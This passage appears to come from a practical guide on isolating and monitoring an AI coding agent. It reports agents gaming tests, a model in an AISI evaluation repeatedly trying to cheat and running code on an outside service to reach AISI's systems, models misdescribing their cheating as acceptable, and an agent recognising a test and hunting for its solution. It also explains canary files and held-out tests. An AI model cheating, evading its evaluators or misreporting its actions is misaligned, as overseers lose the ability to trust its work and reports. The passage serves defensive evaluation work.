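Ana can use the same method on a small scale. If she adds a second mount that makes the shop's test folder read-only, the agent can run the tests but not change them. She can also keep a few tests outside `shop` and run them after the agent has finished. The line that recognises three mugs would fail if one of these tests ordered four.

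### What isolation leaves unknown

If ana replaces configuration C with B, the agent can't read `payroll`, but she doesn't learn what it would have done in C. A model that never looked for the folder and one that searched the whole disk for it may produce the same bug fix. She would need the command log to tell them apart.

The log helps, but it records behaviour only under the conditions of that run. An agent that gives up after one failed search might have continued if the search had found something. In one of AISI's evaluations, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. AISI says the attempt failed because those systems were secure, but could have succeeded against weaker ones. A test with a solvable task might never have revealed this behaviour.

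Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable substitute for the log. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. They often called the attempts acceptable, which AISI says may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

Ana would learn more by leaving a harmless file within the agent's reach. She could put a folder beside `shop` containing a file of invented salaries, include an unusual number in the file, and give the agent a task that doesn't need it. If the number appears in a command's output, the agent has read the file, though perhaps only through a broad search. She should repeat the test with a difficult task and with her usual instructions.

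The model may still recognise the test and behave differently. In one case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce an old bug in a program called jq, but the installed copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.
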